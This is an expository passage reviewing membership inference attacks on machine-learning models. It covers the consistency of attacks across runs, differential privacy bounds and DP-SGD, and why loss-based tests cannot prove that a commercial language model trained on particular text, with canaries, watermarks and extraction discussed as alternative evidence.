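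Requiring all 12 runs to agree is a strict test, because an image is excluded if even one run misses it. But even two runs with identical set-ups agreed on fewer than half the images, which is poor if the purpose is to list people who need protection. Raising the nominal FPR to 0.1% hardly helped. On average, two runs then agreed on 52% of the flagged images, and all 12 agreed on 15%.

LiRA's ranking of the images was steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between two runs. About 70% of the images that were in the top 1% in one run but not in another were still in the top 3% in the other run. An auditor who wants to find the most exposed records should therefore set a generous cutoff or combine several runs.

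None of this makes a particular deployed model safe. Its developer trained it once, and the people whose data it exposes are no safer because a retrained copy might have exposed others instead.

### Five conditions for a real threat

All three authors of the critical review introduced at the start also worked on the re-evaluation. In the review, Jebreel and colleagues list five conditions that an attack must meet together before they count it as a genuine privacy threat:

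- Membership must be able to disclose something sensitive.
- The target's accuracy gap must be at most 10 points.
- The target's accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result.
- At least 95% of the attack's flags must be correct when 10% of candidates are members.
- The attack must be affordable. They rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost.

None of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset that were checked, covering 13 attacks, met the last four conditions at once. Many papers left out the figures needed to check them. Of the 37 combinations with a known accuracy gap, 10 kept it within the limit, and of the 50 with a known test accuracy, 12 had a competitive one. Only 16 of the 61 showed the required precision. The attack by Long and colleagues on MNIST failed only the condition on computation, because it needs 50 extra models.

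This is a fair complaint about the literature, but some of the conditions are too strict for judging how much danger the attacks pose. Training fifty small MNIST networks takes little compute. Training all 256 CIFAR-10 networks for the re-evaluation took about 29 hours, which a determined attacker could manage. The accuracy condition would also exclude the re-evaluation's own CIFAR-10 network trained with measures against overfitting but without pre-training, since its accuracy of 94.1% is just over 5% below the best published figure of 99.5%.

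For sensitive disclosure, the review requires training data that cover the whole population. Otherwise, it argues, an attacker can't infer a hidden attribute with certainty, because the matching record might belong to somebody else. But if the data cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument applies to an attacker who knows a few facts about a person and wants to infer the rest, but not to one who already holds a man's full record and learns his diagnosis from its presence in a cancer clinic's training set. The review accepts that membership itself is a disclosure in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement for complete data.

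### Why an auditor may want the worst case

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes between a model's owner attacking it before release and an outsider making a claim about a real-world model. The owner knows which examples were used in training, the architecture and the training settings, so many assumptions that are unrealistic for an outsider hold for the owner. Lassila and colleagues similarly defend assuming the attacker knows a lot, because a privacy audit should err on the side of caution.

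The rarity of members also matters less to the owner, who can't know in advance what an attacker already knows. Unlike the TPR and FPR, which depend on the model and the attack, the share of members depends on whom the attacker is asking about. An attacker who knows that a neighbour was treated at one of two clinics, for example, might start with a 50% chance that the neighbour is a member.

This reply justifies giving the attacker extra knowledge. It doesn't justify auditing a badly overfitted stand-in for the model that people will use.

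### What differential privacy guarantees

Measures against overfitting reduce exposure on average and promise nothing about any one record. Differential privacy limits what every record can do to the outcome of training. In the definition that Yeom and colleagues use, a training method $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set $Y$ of possible trained models,

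$$P[A(S)\in Y]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(S')\in Y]$$

Now let $Y$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to call a certain example a member. The definition says that training on the example can make this verdict at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as training on a replacement. Averaging over examples and training sets gives

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the FPR from both sides, and using the fact that it can't exceed 1, gives the bound of Yeom and colleagues on the attacker's advantage:

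$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}-1$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the advantage is at most 0.105. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.69. Applying the definition to non-membership verdicts as well gives a tighter limit, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Bound of Yeom and colleagues | Tighter bound | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
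|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.462 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 147 | 0.987 | 14.8% |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.9999 | nearly 100% |

At $\varepsilon=1$ the differential privacy guarantee is still useful, especially when members are rare. An attack that flags an example can multiply the odds that it is a member by at most 2.7, which raises a prior of 1% to no more than 2.7%. At $\varepsilon=10$ the guarantee does not rule out almost perfect detection.

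Developers usually get a differential privacy guarantee by using DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every training step. A second parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceeding the privacy limit set by $\varepsilon$. The noise may hinder real attacks even when $\varepsilon$ is far too large for a meaningful guarantee.

Watson and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD. DP-SGD weakened the attacks at every setting they plotted, but an attack using the loss gap could still identify some members with high precision at $\varepsilon=100$ and $\varepsilon=1000$. It fell to the level of guessing only when $\varepsilon$ approached 1. The images it identified with over 90% precision at $\varepsilon=1000$, but not at 10 or below, were often unusual for their class without being extreme outliers. The uncalibrated attack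 did much worse on the models with large $\varepsilon$, so an auditor who used only a global loss threshold could easily have declared those models safe.

*Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) studied language models that several organisations fine-tune together without sharing their raw data. Each organisation trains a low-rank adapter, and a central server combines the updates and adds noise for differential privacy. At every privacy level tested, three membership inference attacks did no better than guessing. The noise may not be the only reason, since Ilić and colleagues found that adapters leak much less than full fine-tuning even without it.

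The noise usually reduces accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues argue in the critical review that even a 1% loss of performance can be serious in healthcare, and that membership inference is too weak a threat to justify it. Their position is reasonable for a model whose typical patient is hard to detect. But an average is a poor guide to the risk for a patient with an unusual scan, and ordinary measures against overfitting don't guarantee protection.

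### Why a low loss is poor proof of training

Unlike auditors, authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained on their work want to convince a court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership score can do this for a large commercial model, however good the attack.

The argument concerns the false positive rate (FPR). To show that a low loss on an article is strong evidence that a company trained on it, a publisher must show how rarely the loss would be that low if the company had not. That requires training the same kind of model many times on the same data without the article. Only the company knows the data and the settings, and even the company could hardly carry out that much computation. Reference models provide this comparison for a small classifier, but another developer's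 language model doesn't provide it for the target model, because the two differ in far more than whether they were trained on the article.

The FPR on other articles that the model certainly never saw can be a poor substitute for the FPR on the disputed article, as Zhang and colleagues show with an invented example. Suppose that models trained without the disputed article have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A test that flags an article as training data whenever the loss is below 0.5 then has an FPR of zero on the other articles but 50% on the disputed one.

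Newer articles also cover different subjects from older ones, which distorts the comparison. Using only articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces that difference, but it leaves out most of a publisher's articles. The company may also have last collected that publisher's articles years before the official cutoff, in which case the articles from just before the cutoff were not in the training data either.

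A publisher could instead compare the model's loss on the published text with its loss on unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the web. Even if J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne", a model that never trained on the novels would have a much lower loss on the published version than on one about Leo Osborne. It would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews, encyclopaedia entries and fan sites.

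### Near-copies and pooled evidence

Even a sound test might not identify the exact text. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an investigator presenting a flagged record to a judge, and the accused company responding that the same attack also flags similar records the company never used. The investigator can then show that the model memorised something similar to the flagged record, but not which record it came from. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and argues that a positive score does not prove an individual copyright or licensing claim.

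*What Really is a Member?* (2025) argues that membership tests can still be unreliable when near-copies count as members, because someone who can plant text on the web may be able to make a test give the wrong answer about an honest developer's model.

A more promising approach is to pool the weak signals from many documents, as Puerto and colleagues propose for language models. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls this a much easier statistical problem than detecting single members. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, called dataset inference. The tester scores the suspected documents and a set of known non-members, then runs a t-test at the 1% significance level to see whether the suspected documents score higher on average.

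*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the OLMo 2 language model, shows why pooling is attractive. In its best-documented example of testing long documents individually, half the candidates were members, and the test identified only 48 of 1,982 arXiv papers while limiting the share of false claims. Training had left a measurable effect, but the scores mostly failed to detect it. Individual detection worked better on short StackExchange posts.

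But pooling also adds up any other difference between the two sets, such as published articles being more polished than drafts. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore applies to dataset inference too, and they say so explicitly.

### Evidence with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound in a laboratory, where researchers can retrain models without a given example, and useful for auditing differential privacy or choosing which generated texts to check for copying. To prove that a commercial model was trained on particular data, they recommend three other kinds of evidence.

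The simplest is a canary, a meaningless string that the publisher picks at random from a large set and hides in the published page. Later, the publisher ranks all the strings in the set by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the canary, and its presence didn't influence anything else in the training data, the real canary is no more likely than any other string to rank near the top. For a set of $N$ strings,

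$$P(\text{the canary ranks among the best }k)\le\frac{k}{N}$$

If the publisher picks the canary at random from 10,000 strings, it would rank in the top 10 by chance at most 0.1% of the time. The publisher doesn't need to know how the company trained the model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's own choice. The ranking could even use the loss gap, as long as the choice of canary didn't influence the reference models. But this works only for pages published with a canary, and a company that strips hidden text from web pages may remove the canary before training.

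A watermark spreads a similar random signal through the text itself. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher's text slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text learns the same preference, which a statistical test can detect in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the preference when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

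For text that is already public, the remaining option is to make the model reproduce it. If a model given a short prompt continues with a long, unpredictable passage word for word, it is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Zhang and colleagues reason that the false positive rate (FPR) is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For a few sentences of ordinary prose, the number of plausible continuations is enormous, so the FPR is very low. They can't calculate it exactly, however, and a passage widely quoted online may have reached the model through someone else's page. Extraction can also miss training data that a loss-based attack detects, as it did for Hayes and colleagues, so a publisher who fails to extract a work has not shown that the company didn't train on it.
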